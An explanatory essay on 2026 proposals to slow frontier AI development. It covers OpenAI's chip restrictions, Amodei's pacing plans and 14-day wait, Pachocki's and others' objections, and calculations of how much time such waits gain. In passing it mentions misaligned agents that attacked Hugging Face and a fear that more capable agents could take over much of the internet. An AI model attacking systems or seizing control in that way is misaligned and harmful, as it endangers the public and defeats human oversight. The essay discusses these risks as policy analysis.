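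According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by The Next Web, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the restrictions of 7 August. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI, as intended, but hardly slowed OpenAI overall. The figures don't show what the chips were doing, so some of the other work may have been harmless or even useful for safety.

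A two-week pause gains at most two weeks, and many people inside the companies wanted more. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for ways to slow the automated development of AI. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the improvement of AI without halting it. He proposed first giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

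Amodei's argument depends on current models being useful to study. He did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or carry out attacks to a significant degree. Studying their dangers, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

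This is close to a demonstration view, but with a time limit. People can learn little about dangerous models from ones that are too weak, and may not get a chance to apply what they learn from ones that are too strong. Amodei thinks the useful period is now but may be short. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

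A slowdown gains more time the earlier it starts. If developers halve their pace when a critical level is 12 months away, they gain 12 months, but if they wait until it is three months away, they gain only three. If METR is right, halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to its pace in 2024 and 2025, when few people thought AI was developing slowly.

### The case for continuing

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki reached a conclusion similar to Amodei's. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

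He also gave the best argument against slowing down: people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. Defenders do need better tools if attackers are getting them, so the argument isn't quite circular, but it depends on attackers continuing to improve. If all the leading developers slowed down together, attackers would have weaker models too, and defenders would have less need to hurry.

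Pachocki's second point, that progress in safety has often come from general progress, is harder to answer. For example, developers could read a model's chain of thought only after they had built models that reason in words. If the next important safety method also requires a more capable model, a slowdown could delay the method along with the danger. This is a reason to continue some research, but not necessarily at full speed, since most of what can go wrong with existing models remains unsolved.

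Others rejected the slowdown Amodei called for, including President Trump, the investor David Sacks, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. Trump's reason was competition. Alberto's essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

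Competition is a strong argument against a slowdown by one company or country. If rivals are several months behind, a leader that stops completely keeps its lead for several months at most, well short of Amodei's year or two. Slowing down gains more time if rivals progress partly by copying the leader. Amodei wants to prevent copying and keep advanced chips out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If those measures worked, they would lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown, but they might also make China less willing to agree to a joint one.

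### Fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for a law limiting the speed of self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait. Safety and security research would be exempt.

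The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of models would lead to extremely powerful AI, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

The delay would be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast.

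- In 14 days with the previous model, researchers do as much as they would do without AI in 23.8 days.
- With the new model this would have taken 11.9 days.
- The wait has therefore delayed them by about 2.1 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 13.5.

If the new model instead made research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait would delay them by about 11.6 days. The rule therefore adds little delay when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when one is far better, which is when people would most want extra time. Even so, 14 days is very little time for outsiders to examine such a model.

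Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This partly answers the old question of what anyone would do with a pause. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can confirm either date, and that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November while it was calling for a slower pace. Embedded evaluators could in principle check the dates, if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

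Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the American lead is short but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. He thinks people need many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and that no lead is long enough for that. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.
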